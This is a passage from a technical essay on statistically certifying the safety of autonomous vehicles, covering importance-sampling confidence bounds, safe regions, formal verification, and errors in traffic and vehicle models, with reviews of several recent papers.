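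The July argument about the system-model error has a similar gap. The real car never fails inside Ω, so any simulated failure there is a false alarm, and excluding Ω removes it. But removing false alarms can increase the net error, because they can cancel missed failures. Suppose the real car would fail in ten of the tested scenarios, and the simulator produces eight of these failures plus two false alarms inside Ω. Both totals are ten, so the net error is zero. Excluding Ω lowers the simulated total to eight, which makes the estimate too low.

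In the later version, the split changes neither model error. The scenarios in Ω contribute nothing to either integral because f is zero there, and the differences outside Ω are the same as before. In the July version, the engineers need an accurate traffic model only outside Ω, so the worst mismatch they have to allow for may be smaller. This more modest benefit makes the environment-model error easier to bound but doesn't reduce it.

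### Formal proofs, tests and world models

A larger safe region would leave less to sampling, and a proof covering all of operation would leave nothing to it. He and colleagues argue that such a proof fails for complex systems because formal methods require *intermediate models*, such as a reachable set, which is a region certain to contain every position a vehicle could get to. To cover all the unusual cases, engineers have to enlarge these models until they also include many events that could never happen. A car that had to allow for every movement a van could physically make would hardly be able to drive in traffic.

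Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM can handle random events but need a complete list of states and transition probabilities, which nobody has for city traffic. As He and colleagues point out, real systems can fail even in scenarios that engineers have verified as safe, because the models used in the proof were not accurate enough. The same objection applies to their own safe region, though with a smaller region engineers can choose cases in which the models are accurate.

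They also find tests alone insufficient, because simulators can severely underestimate the risk and road tests are slow, costly and dangerous. They instead propose learning the distribution of scenarios from data, for example with generative neural networks, and drawing test scenarios from it. They expect this implicit model to reduce or even avoid the problems of models built on explicit assumptions.

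In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) emphasize explicit models instead. They want every safety-critical AI system to have a quantitative guarantee with three components: a *world model* that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* that defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that shows the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee can be a proof for all inputs or an upper bound on the probability of harm. Both groups therefore accept a probabilistic claim and differ mainly over how to represent the world.

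Dalrymple and colleagues agree that testing alone is not enough. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better theoretical understanding of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. A million safe miles may show that an autonomous car fails less than about once per million miles, but only while its surroundings stay the same. If human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, the result may no longer hold, because what He and colleagues call the environment-model error has grown since the test.

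They rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. At level 0 there is no explicit model, and the assumptions about the world are hidden in the training data. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. At level 2 a program learns models of cause and effect that people can test against known science, and at level 3 human experts have checked such models completely. A level 4 model comes with a formal proof that it follows from the laws of physics. Level 5 again needs no model, because the guarantee covers every possible world. Simulated traffic with neural networks as drivers, which He and colleagues favour for its flexibility, belongs at about level 1.

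An obvious objection is that the world is too complex for an accurate explicit model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that an explicit model at least makes them visible. This is a good answer to the claim that learned distributions avoid such assumptions. For example, the method of He and colleagues still needs a bound on the difference between learned and real traffic, which requires an assumption about real traffic, such as that future drivers will resemble the recorded ones.

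An explicit model can still differ substantially from reality. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including the model's own uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A ten-second cut-in with ten steps per second has 100 steps, so keeping the allowance for model errors below 10⁻⁶ requires an ε of at most 10⁻⁸ per step. Few models of human drivers, whether hand-written or learned by a neural network, could meet that standard.

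Dalrymple and colleagues therefore propose modelling people with a set of possible behaviours, without giving their probabilities, and using a verifier to check the system against each one. This is close to how He and colleagues treat adversarial variables in the worst case, and it has the same drawback. The proof is too cautious if the set is wide, and may leave out what people actually do if the set is narrow. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a single guarantee to combine strict models of the machine with looser models of the people around it. The safe region makes a similar division, using formal proof where the models are reliable and sampling where they are not.

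## Finite-sample guarantees for weighted tests, and their limit

The 2025 framework still has no bound on sampling error that holds for the number of runs actually made. Statisticians have had such bounds for plain sampling since the 1930s. The bounds for weighted tests are more recent and can require far more runs than the published acceleration factors suggest.

### Why the usual interval fails

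The standard 95% confidence interval, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), treats the estimate as normally distributed. Bai and Lam (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, simulated plain tests of an event with a probability of 10⁻⁶ and counted how often the interval contained the true value. With an average of 5 failures per test, the interval contained it in only 87% of 100,000 tests. This rose to 93% with an average of 10 or 30 failures, and it took an average of about 50 to reach 95%.

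Most of these errors make the system look safer than it is, because a low failure count both lowers the interval and narrows it. The number of failures approximately follows a Poisson distribution. If its mean is 5, the whole interval lies below the true probability whenever the test produces two failures or fewer, which happens 12.5% of the time. The whole interval lies above the true probability only 0.5% of the time.

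A longer test helps, but engineers cannot easily tell when it is long enough. Under the Berry–Esseen bound on the error of the normal approximation, the actual confidence of an upper limit could differ from the stated one by up to 0.47/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures, even if the variance were known exactly. That is 9 percentage points with 30 expected failures, and getting it below one point takes more than 2,200. Bai and Lam also point out that an engineer who sees 30 failures and concludes that np is about 30 is already relying on the kind of approximation in question.

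The *exact binomial limit*, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, uses the binomial distribution instead of the normal distribution. If a test produces k failures, the upper limit is the largest p for which k or fewer failures would occur with probability at least δ. For k = 0 this gives (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, the condition for the failure-free test. In the simulations, the two-sided exact interval contained the true value in 95% to 98% of tests. Bai and Lam recommend it whenever the confidence level has to be guaranteed.

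The exact limit does not apply to a weighted test, because the number of failures no longer determines the risk. In the worked example, the half-and-half mixture produced about 100 failures in 20,000 runs. At 95% confidence, this shows that the car fails in at most 0.59% of test runs. To turn this into a limit on the risk, the engineers have to multiply it by a weight. With the observed weight of 0.0002, the limit would be 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is too low if the car has the hidden fault and a true risk of 2 × 10⁻⁶. With a weight of 2, the largest any failure could have, the limit of 0.012 is valid but far too high.

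### Giving every failure the same weight

Computer scientists addressed this problem in *statistical model checking*. They describe a system as states linked by random transitions, simulate many runs, and calculate a confidence interval for the probability that the system has a given property. Barbot, Haddad and Picaronny (2012), in *Coupling and Importance Sampling for Statistical Model Checking*, noted that importance sampling in this field mostly relied on heuristics and gave only approximate intervals. As far as they knew, theirs was the first importance-sampling method with a true confidence interval.

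One of their examples has two queues in series. A failure occurs if the total number of customers reaches a limit before both queues are empty. The researchers built a smaller, pessimistic model in which customers have to stay in the first queue once the second reaches a set length. This makes failure more likely, and the model has few enough states for a computer to calculate m(s), the probability of failure from each state s. In the full simulation, they multiplied the probability of each transition from s to s′ by m(s′)/m(s), which made steps towards failure more frequent.

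The weight of such a step is m(s)/m(s′). Along a run from the starting state s₀ to an overflow, where m equals 1, the intermediate factors cancel:

m(s₀)/m(s₁) × m(s₁)/m(s₂) × … × m(sₖ)/1 = m(s₀).

Each run therefore contributes either 0 or m(s₀). The exact binomial limit applies again, and multiplying it by m(s₀) gives a limit on the risk.

This works only if the altered probabilities of leaving a state never add up to more than 1. If they add up to less, the simulator uses the remaining probability to end the run and count it as harmless. Barbot and colleagues proved the condition by coupling. They ran two copies of the pessimistic model side by side and showed that the copy with the worse start always overflows if the other does. Where the condition fails, engineers can rescale the probabilities, but the weights then have no upper limit and the guarantee no longer holds.

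In one test, the overflow probability was 3.8 × 10⁻³¹. After 20,000 runs, the width of the interval was about a fortieth of this probability, and a sixth of the width from an earlier method. For a much larger queue, the researchers estimated a probability of 7 × 10⁻¹³⁰. The method worked badly for another property of the same queues, because the pessimistic model made failure much more likely than it really was.

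Barbot and colleagues extended the approach to continuous time in *Importance Sampling for Model Checking of Continuous Time Markov Chains*. *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking* (2012) used the cross-entropy method to choose the proposal. A pessimistic model of a car controlled by neural networks would be much harder to build, because this would require proving that the real software never does worse than the model.

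### A bound for varying weights

In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Elizabeth Dietrich and colleagues derive a limit for failures with different weights. They need to know only the largest possible weight W, which a defensive mixture keeps at or below 1/(1 − λ).

They start from a result that Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil published in 2009, the *empirical Bernstein bound*. It applies to independent outcomes between 0 and 1, and its derivation has three steps:

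1. If the true variance σ² is known, an older inequality shows that the true mean exceeds the sample mean by at most √(2σ² ln(2/δ)/n) + ln(2/δ)/(3n), except with probability δ/2.
2. The true standard deviation is rarely much larger than the sample standard deviation √V. Except with probability δ/2, σ is at most √V + √(2 ln(2/δ)/(n − 1)).
3. Substituting this limit for σ in the first formula adds at most 2 ln(2/δ)/(n − 1). Together with the 1/3 already there, the coefficient becomes 2 + 1/3 = 7/3.

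The true mean therefore exceeds the sample mean by at most

√(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

except with probability δ.

A weighted outcome f(x)w(x) lies between 0 and W instead of between 0 and 1. Dietrich and colleagues divide every outcome by W, apply the bound, and multiply the result by W again. The first term keeps its form, because the standard deviation scales with the outcomes, while the last term gains a factor of W. Since the weighted outcomes average p, the result is

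p ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7W ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

with confidence 1 − δ. V is now the sample variance of the weighted outcomes.

The first added term resembles the margin of a normal interval and equals 2.7 standard errors at δ = 0.05. The second term covers the possibility that the sample variance is too small because the test missed rare outcomes with large weights. It depends on how large such an outcome could be, so a good proposal reduces it only if W also falls.

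The theorem as printed in the paper has the last term inside the square root and multiplies the whole root by W. But the proof gives the formula above, and the experimental results fit only that formula.

The guarantee requires independent draws from a single proposal, with the number of runs chosen in advance. Engineers can train the proposal on earlier runs but must leave those runs out of the final estimate. Adding runs until the bound falls below the threshold also invalidates the guarantee. To check the bound at ten points during the test, engineers can give each check a tenth of δ, which raises the ln(2/δ) term from 3.7 to 6.0.

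### The cruise-control and quadrotor tests

A *viable initial set* contains the starting conditions from which a system should meet its specification. Engineers often calculate this set from a simplified model. Dietrich and colleagues wanted to know how often a more realistic model fails when it starts inside the set.

Their program first searches for failures with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the outcome at untested points and the uncertainty of each prediction. It mostly tests uncertain points near the predicted boundary between success and failure, and occasionally a random one. It then encloses the predicted failures in a flat-sided region and draws a share λ of the final test runs uniformly from that region and the rest from the nominal distribution. If the Gaussian process is wrong, the test becomes less efficient, but the bound remains valid.

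In the first experiment, a car had to brake behind another without hitting it. The researchers calculated the viable set for braking at 8 metres per second squared and then tested it with braking at only 3. The failures clustered in a small region near the edge of the set. The failure probability, estimated from 100 million plain runs, was 0.00845, or about one in 118.

The gap between the weighted bound and the true value shrank nearly as 1/n, while the gap for the exact binomial limit from plain runs shrank roughly as 1/√n. The 1/n rate means that the last term still makes up most of the gap. As the test grows, V approaches a fixed value for a given proposal, so the first term, which shrinks only as 1/√n, eventually dominates and the faster rate ends. Dietrich and colleagues associate the 1/n rate with an ideal proposal for which V approaches zero, but a defensive mixture cannot reach that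 ideal because its nominal share keeps producing harmless runs.

The second experiment simulated a four-rotor drone (a quadrotor) described by 12 variables. During a five-second flight, it had to rise above 0.92 metres within the first second, stay above that height, and remain below 1.5 metres throughout. The failure probability was about 0.0137. With a million runs, λ = 0.15 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the weighted bound was 0.0138 and the binomial limit from plain sampling was 0.0143. The formula displayed in the theorem would have given more than 0.02.

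These experiments show that the weighted bound can be tighter than the binomial one, but failures are not rare in either system. A million plain flights of the quadrotor would contain about 13,700 failures. At 95% confidence and W = 2, the last term of the weighted bound is about 17/n. A binomial limit has a smaller margin than this until a plain test of the same length would produce about 90 failures, so for a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ the weighted bound can be tighter only beyond about 90 million runs.

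### The worked example, certified

The car in the worked example has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, all of it from hard cut-ins. At δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) is 3.69. After 20,000 runs of the half-and-half mixture, the three parts of the bound are typically

10⁻⁶ + 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ + 8.6 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 0.00086.

The estimate has a relative error of only 10%, but the certified limit, 0.00086, is about 860 times the estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the last term. The limit holds despite the hidden fault, since it is well above the true risk of 2 × 10⁻⁶, but it is too high to be useful. Even 20,000 plain runs without a failure would give a lower limit, 0.00015.

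Reducing the last term to 10⁻⁶ takes 17 million runs, nearly six times the 3 million that plain testing needs, if no failures occur, to show that the risk is at most 10⁻⁶. A factor of two arises because the mixture draws ordinary scenarios half as often as plain sampling does. The remaining factor of 2.9 arises because the inequality is looser than the exact binomial limit.

Now suppose the engineers have proved that the car never fails in ordinary cut-ins. Runs without a failure contribute zero whatever their weight, so W only has to be the largest weight among scenarios where the car could fail. With the same 20,000 runs, the proof lowers W from 2 to 0.0002 and the bound from 0.00086 to 1.4 × 10⁻⁶.

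If the engineers also stop testing ordinary cut-ins, every run has a weight of 0.0001. The bound is then

10⁻⁶ + 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.4 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁶.

| Test | Runs | Largest weight of a possible failure | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, no failure seen | 20,000 | 1 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Half-and-half mixture | 20,000 | 2 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Half-and-half mixture | 17 million | 2 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
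| Half-and-half mixture, ordinary cut-ins proved safe | 20,000 | 0.0002 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Hard cut-ins only, ordinary ones proved safe | 20,000 | 0.0001 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

In the last test all the weights are equal, so the engineers can use the exact binomial limit instead. With 200 failures in 20,000 runs, that limit is 1.12 × 10⁻⁶. Plain sampling would need about 200 million runs to collect as many failures and reach the same limit. The safe region therefore provides a certified acceleration factor of 1/ρ, or 10,000.

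### Why no proposal avoids the cost

A sharper inequality could bring the 17 million runs closer to 3 million, but not much below that. This is because, unless we know where failures are impossible, every proposal requires the same minimum number of runs as plain testing with no failures.

Take a threshold θ of 10⁻⁶ and divide operation into a million groups of scenarios, each with a nominal probability of 10⁻⁶. Under any proposal, the probabilities of the groups add up to 1, so at least one group has a probability of 10⁻⁶ or less. Now compare two cars. The first never fails, while the second fails in every scenario of that group and nowhere else, so its risk is θ. (Making the group very slightly larger would put the car above the threshold.)

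As long as no run lands in the group, the two cars produce identical test results. A procedure that passes the flawless car must then pass the other one as well. The probability that all n runs miss the group is at least (1 − θ)ⁿ. To keep it at or below δ, the engineers need about

n ≥ ln(1/δ)/θ.

This is the number of runs a plain test needs when no failures occur, which is 3 million for θ = 10⁻⁶ and 95% confidence. Plain sampling gives every group a probability of exactly θ. A proposal that draws some groups more often has to draw others less often, and it needs more runs to rule out failures in those.

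If the procedure is allowed to reject a flawless car 5% of the time, the minimum falls from 3 million to 2.3 million runs. Finding some failures does not reduce the minimum. If the known failures have a total probability of p₁, the test still has to rule out hidden failures with a total probability of θ − p₁, which takes about ln(1/δ)/(θ − p₁) runs.

Importance sampling has no advantage even if faults are placed at random, rather than where the proposal seldom samples. If operation is divided into a very large number of equally probable cells, and a fault affects a randomly chosen share θ of them, then any n different cells are all harmless with a probability of about (1 − θ)ⁿ, however the engineers chose them. An adaptive search does no better, because until the first failure it has only harmless results to learn from. Near misses can guide it only if failures tend to occur near them.

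A similar argument appears in theoretical computer science. Goldreich's *A Sample of Samplers* surveys algorithms that estimate a function's average by evaluating it at chosen points. To distinguish a function that is zero everywhere from one that is non-zero on a share ε of its inputs, an algorithm has to evaluate at least one non-zero point. Goldreich calls finding such a point the *hitting problem*. If the inputs are scenarios and the non-zero values are failures, this is the problem of the two cars. The argument also covers importance sampling, because the algorithms can choose their points in any way.

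Goldreich also gives a lower limit on the number of samples needed to estimate any average to within ±ε, and this limit grows as ln(1/δ)/ε². A safety test needs fewer samples because it only has to distinguish a risk near zero from one above θ, so its minimum sample count grows as 1/θ instead of 1/θ².

The published acceleration factors are consistent with the lower limit because they describe the precision of an estimate for one car, assuming that its observed failures are representative. A certificate has to hold for every car that could have produced the same results. A highway test with an acceleration factor of 2,000 may therefore give a precise estimate of the crash rate without proving that the rate is below a threshold.

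Knowledge of a safe region changes the calculation. If failures can occur only in a share ρ of operation, that share contains ρ/θ groups, and under any proposal at least one of them has a probability of θ/ρ or less. The minimum falls to

n ≥ ρ ln(1/δ)/θ.

With ρ = 0.0001 and θ = 10⁻⁶, the test takes about 300 runs for a car that never fails. Its certified acceleration factor can therefore reach 1/ρ, but no proposal can raise it further without more knowledge.

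### Assumptions that could replace a formal proof

This knowledge can come from a pessimistic model instead of a formal proof. The model of Barbot and colleagues puts an upper bound on the failure probability before the test begins, without identifying any scenario as safe. If the model's failure probability is m, about m ln(1/δ)/θ runs without a failure are enough. A safe region Ω is the special case in which the model assumes that every scenario outside Ω ends in failure, so m equals ρ.

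Monotonicity, the assumption behind the method of Arief and colleagues, can reduce the number of runs even further. If closing speed alone determined the outcome and a faster approach were never safer, the engineers could test the car at the speed that only one van in a million exceeds. If the car passed that single run, its risk would be at most 10⁻⁶, with no statistical error. With several variables, more runs are necessary, and the method still assumes that no fault appears only in gentle cut-ins.

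The engineers might instead assume that the outcome changes smoothly. Suppose they know that moving the van's starting position by one metre changes the smallest gap during the encounter by at most one metre. A run with a smallest gap of five metres then shows that all starting positions within five metres are safe, if everything else stays the same. This works well for a few variables, but if each variable needs ten test values, 15 variables require 10¹⁵ runs. The assumption fails if the software suddenly loses track of a vehicle, because a tiny change in the scenario can then turn a wide gap into a collision.

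Plain testing can provide the missing evidence for ordinary scenarios without assumptions of this kind. To show at 95% confidence that ordinary cut-ins contribute at most 10⁻⁶ to the risk, the engineers need about 3 million runs without a failure. This saves no testing the first time, but they might reuse the result after a software update that affects only emergency braking, if they can show that the update leaves the car's behaviour in ordinary cut-ins unchanged.

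Expert judgement is the easiest source to obtain but the hardest to check. Engineers who are 99% sure that ordinary cut-ins are safe could count the remaining 1% against an error allowance of 5%, which leaves 4% for the test. The resulting 95% then depends on whether their 99% is justified as well as on the test procedure. Their judgement would have to cover faults that nobody has imagined, which are easy to overlook.

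DNV, a Norwegian assurance company that employs one of Dietrich's co-authors, describes the resulting certificate as conditional evidence. In DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, the conditions include the statistical requirements of the bound, a simulator or physical test that represents the real system well enough, and an appropriate nominal distribution. The last two concern the system-model and environment-model errors, which the weighted bound does not cover. DNV argues that such evidence is still valuable if engineers state the assumptions openly, so that others can examine and challenge them.

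## Errors that re-weighting leaves in place: the simulated system and its surroundings

In the importance weight p(x)/q(x), p(x) is the nominal probability of scenario x, which engineers take from a traffic model. The confidence bounds for weighted tests assume that this model is correct. If it is wrong, the estimate converges to the failure probability in the modeled traffic instead of real traffic, and more runs do not correct the error.

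Suppose hard cut-ins make up 0.0001 of real operation, as in the worked example, but the traffic model gives them only half that frequency. The half-and-half mixture still draws hard scenarios in about half its runs, and the car still fails in 1% of them. But each failure now has a weight of about 0.0001 instead of 0.0002, so the average per run is

0.005 × 0.0001 = 5 × 10⁻⁷,

which is half the true risk. After 20,000 runs the reported relative error is 10%, and after 2 million it is 1%, while the estimate stays 50% too low. Checking that the weights average 1 does not reveal the mistake, because they do so for any modelled distribution, right or wrong.

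More generally, let r(x) be the real density of scenario x. If the model gives some probability to every failure that can really occur, the risk of the same car in real traffic is

∫ f(x) r(x) dx = p × (average of r(x)/p(x) over the simulated failures).

A model can therefore be badly wrong about ordinary driving without affecting the risk estimate, but it has to be accurate in the scenarios where the car fails, which have the least data. The Michigan recordings contain only about 17 hard cut-ins. A data set of that size would contain on average 0.17 cut-ins in which the car fails, so most such data sets would have none.

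Small errors also multiply over a long interaction. If a crash requires three unusual decisions in a row, and the model underestimates the probability of each by 20%, the estimated risk is 0.8³ ≈ 0.51 times the true risk.

### How the amount of traffic data limits precision

Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, call the error from limited traffic data *input uncertainty*. Let κ̂ stand for the parameters that the engineers fitted to their recordings. The variance of the estimate then has two parts:

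Var(p̂) = Var(E[p̂ | κ̂]) + E[Var(p̂ | κ̂)].

The uncertainty in the estimated risk has two parts. The first is how much the result would change if the engineers had recorded a different but equally typical set of drives. The second is the ordinary sampling error. The usual confidence interval includes only the second part, so it contains the true risk less often than its stated confidence level implies.

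In the cut-in example, 17 recordings leave a 24% error in the frequency of hard cut-ins. Combining this with the 10% sampling error from 20,000 runs gives a total error of 26%. Making a hundred times as many runs lowers the total only to 24%. The engineers need 100 hard cut-ins to know the frequency to within 10%, which means recording about a million closing lane changes over some 7.6 million miles of driving, at the rate in the Michigan data. Ordinary cars can make these recordings, which remain useful after a software update as long as traffic does not change.

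Fitting a curve reduces the amount of data needed. Suppose a crash occurs when an exponentially distributed quantity with mean m exceeds a limit c. The crash probability is e^(−c/m), which equals 10⁻⁶ when c is 13.8 times the mean. A 1% error in the mean changes the estimated crash probability by about 14%. The mean estimated from k recordings has a relative error of 1/√k, so reducing the error in the crash probability to 10% takes about 19,000 recordings instead of a million.

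The saving depends entirely on the shape of the curve. The most extreme of 19,000 recorded values would typically be about ten times the mean, so the data could not show whether the curve is still exponential at 13.8 times the mean. The Michigan group's two lane-change studies suggest how much the choice of curve can matter. The simpler traffic model gave a crash probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁶ per lane change, and the later piecewise model gave 7.4 × 10⁻⁷, although other differences between the tests may explain part of the gap.

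To measure input uncertainty, Huang and colleagues use the *bootstrap*, a method that treats the available data as a stand-in for the population they came from:

1. Generate many alternative parameter values, for example by resampling the recordings and refitting the model each time.
2. Estimate the crash probability for each alternative.
3. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of these estimates as the confidence interval.

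With 1,000 alternatives and 20,000 runs for each, the second step would normally take 20 million runs. Huang and colleagues avoid them by re-weighting the original runs. The outcome f(xⱼ) of each run is already known, and a new traffic model changes only the numerator of its weight:

p̂ᵢ = (1/n) Σ f(xⱼ) p(xⱼ; κᵢ)/q(xⱼ).

The whole calculation needs no further simulation. The new weights can become very large if the parameters are highly uncertain, which Huang and colleagues regard as a sign that the traffic model is unreliable anyway. They also tested several versions of the first step on an exponential distribution. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true mean in 85% to 92% of trials with 10 data points, and in 94% to 95% of trials with 100.

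These intervals assume that the true distribution belongs to the fitted family. If the engineers fit an exponential curve and the real tail is heavier, every bootstrap alternative is also exponential, so its tail is too light as well.

### Calibrating simulated traffic to real crashes

A simulator with many interacting drivers needs probabilities for whole sequences of decisions. Engineers can estimate these by counting how often recorded drivers chose each manoeuvre in similar situations, or by training a neural network on the recordings, as Yan and colleagues did in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023). But a model that reproduces ordinary speeds and gaps between vehicles may still produce too many or too few crashes, because the recordings contain hardly any.

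*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore calibrates its simulated traffic against crash statistics. Its assessment programme first appeared in a 2025 paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, and includes a Driving Intelligence Test that estimates a car's crash rate with the 2021 method of altering critical moments.

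Simulated drivers in this programme make human errors. At each time step, a driver has a small probability of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. Depending on the situation, this can lead to a dangerous lane change, a missed red light or a conflict in a roundabout. The researchers then adjust the probabilities of the different errors until the crash types occur in realistic proportions. If Iᵢ is the factor by which they multiply the probability of error i, and Aₖᵢ is that error's contribution to crashes of type k, the predicted frequency of that crash type is

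R̂ₖ = Σᵢ Aₖᵢ Iᵢ.

An optimisation program chooses factors between 0.5 and 2 that minimise the total difference from the real frequencies.

An invented example has two errors, overlooking the car ahead and overlooking a car alongside. At first the simulator produces 10 rear-end crashes, 8 of them from the first error and 2 from the second. It also produces 5 sideswipes, 1 from the first and 4 from the second. The real figures for the same distance are 9 and 8, so the factors have to satisfy

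8I₁ + 2I₂ = 9 and I₁ + 4I₂ = 8.

The solution is I₁ ≈ 0.67 and I₂ ≈ 1.83. Simulated drivers should overlook the car ahead a third less often and the car alongside nearly twice as often.

The formula assumes that doubling an error's probability doubles the number of crashes it causes. This fails, for example, when a crash requires two drivers to make the same error at once, because doubling the error's probability then quadruples the number of those crashes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption "holds only locally". They rerun the simulation and recalculate the factors after each adjustment until the crash frequencies settle.

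### What a matching crash rate proves

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.93 crashes per million miles in its calibrated simulated traffic, compared with a real rate of 3.00 from five years of Michigan crash data. The simulated roads copied Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, and the mix of crash types was close to Ann Arbor's.

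This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The calibration adjusts the simulator until its crashes match real statistics, so a close match mainly shows that the optimisation worked. A more independent test would compare the simulator with data from a city or period not used in the calibration. Liu and colleagues also had no real data on traffic density, speeds or waiting times at signals to compare with the simulated values.

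A simulation can also reproduce the correct crash rate for human drivers and still contain an error that matters for a self-driving car. Suppose simulated drivers cut in dangerously 10 times per million miles, and the driver behind fails to avoid a crash in 30% of cases. This gives 3 crashes per million miles, but so do 100 dangerous cut-ins with a failure rate of 3%. The self-driving car replaces the driver behind, so it would face ten times as many dangerous cut-ins in the second simulation as in the first. Crash statistics determine only the product of the cut-in rate and the failure rate. To separate the two, engineers also need data on near misses, in which the driver behind reacted in time.

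Part II tested a simulated car running Autoware.Universe, the latest version of the open-source driving system from the 2023 track tests. Over about 3,500 laps of the simulated Mcity roads, its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. This difference is so large that the traffic model could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the verdict, but an error by a factor of two could decide whether a car about as safe as a human driver passes.

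The test also uncovered faults in the software. In one small roundabout, another vehicle encroached slightly on the car's lane, and the car planned a new path and then got stuck. The developers fixed the problem after the researchers reported it. At a junction, the car stopped for a vehicle on the crossing road because its prediction software didn't account for the red light facing that vehicle. Researchers can find such faults without accurate scenario probabilities, but they need accurate probabilities to estimate how often the faults would cause harm.

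One formula in Part I needs correcting before anyone could verify the weights. The text describes the altered probabilities as a weighted average of natural behaviour and criticality, as in a defensive mixture, but the printed formula omits the natural-behaviour term and multiplies the rest by 3,000, which would make the probabilities add up to 3,000 instead of 1.

The programme's other component, the Behavioral Competency Test, resembles a driving exam with 14 set tasks. Autoware passed 6. In the worst task, a pedestrian crossed the road away from a crosswalk, and 79% of the cases ended in a collision. Autoware passed the cut-in task, which consisted of 36 cases run three times each. Liu and colleagues chose these cases for a confidence level of 95%, but they assume that a car passing one case will also pass similar ones. In their cut-in example, they set the probability of a hidden failure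 near a passed case to zero. Without this assumption, passing 36 randomly drawn cases would show only that the car fails in less than about 8% of such cut-ins.

### Using records of real crashes

Human drivers usually brake or swerve before a crash, but simulated vehicles trained to cause crashes often keep accelerating into the other car. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents CrashSim, which uses real crashes as templates to make simulated ones more lifelike.

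CrashSim starts from a recorded scene of ordinary city driving. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, uses a map of the scene to pick a vehicle that might come into conflict with the test car. CrashSim then searches for a similar encounter in a library of reconstructed crashes and near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study of everyday driving. A diffusion model generates new movements for the surrounding vehicles, guided by how the chosen vehicle's counterpart moved in the real encounter and when its driver began to react.

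In real crashes, the emergency response made up 32% of the sequence of events, compared with 22% in CrashSim's crashes and 12% when CrashSim ran without its crash library. The *total variation distance* between CrashSim's mix of crash types and national statistics was 0.093, or 0.281 without the vision-language model. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares.

A distance of 0.093 means the share of any group of crash types is off by at most 9.3 percentage points. This is a modest error for a category that makes up half of all crashes, but a category with a real share of 5% could appear with any share from zero to 14.3%. If a self-driving car fails mainly in that category, its estimated risk could be nearly three times the true value, or zero. Lane-change crashes were overrepresented because the recorded city scenes contained many vehicles in adjacent lanes.

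Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to build a collection of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, and tested five planning programs on it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the programs' scores differed by 0.58, compared with 0.08 in the original scenes. The collection therefore makes differences between the programs easier to see, but it does not provide a crash rate. The researchers selected scenes that could turn dangerous and did not calculate how often each one would occur on the road, so the results have no importance weights.

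Real crashes are also limited as templates because they show how human drivers fail. Crash libraries may contain nothing like a crash caused by a fault that only software has, such as suddenly losing track of a slow van.

### Measuring the difference between the simulated and the real car

The system-model error remains even if the simulated traffic is perfect. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap between simulation and reality to the sensor signals that the driving software receives and the behaviour of the simulated people, but they measure neither. In their crash-rate tests, both in the simulator and on the track, they gave Autoware the true positions of all other vehicles, so the results could not include failures to detect a vehicle. On the track, a real Lincoln running Autoware had crashes consistent with the simulated ones, but Liu and colleagues report no track crash rate to compare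 with the simulated rate.

They also tested a Tesla with its own cameras and software against robotic dummies of a car and a child. It passed all ten cases. Even if the cases had been drawn at random, ten passes would show only that the failure rate was below 26%, at 95% confidence.

Some numbers for the gap come from Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, who fitted a simple car-following formula to road data from six production cars with adaptive cruise control. The typical difference between the modelled and the real acceleration, measured as a root mean square, ranged from 0.12 to 0.35 metres per second squared. If an error of 0.35 persisted in one direction for five seconds, the simulated car would end up

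½ × 0.35 × 5² ≈ 4.4 metres

from where the real car would be, which could turn a near miss into a collision or the reverse. But a proof needs the error in the failure probability, and an average over recorded driving may say little about an emergency. The fitted formula doesn't include a separate emergency brake, for example.

A more direct method is to run the same scenarios in the simulator and with the real car on a track, where simulated traffic surrounds it, and count how often the outcomes differ. The system-model error cannot exceed the probability that they differ. Suppose 1,000 paired tests of hard cut-ins produce no disagreement. At 95% confidence, the outcomes then differ in at most 0.3% of hard cut-ins. Since hard cut-ins make up 0.0001 of operation, their contribution to the system-model error is at most

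0.0001 × 0.003 = 3 × 10⁻⁷,

which is exactly the allowance in the earlier error budget. At five minutes per test, this takes about 83 hours on the track.

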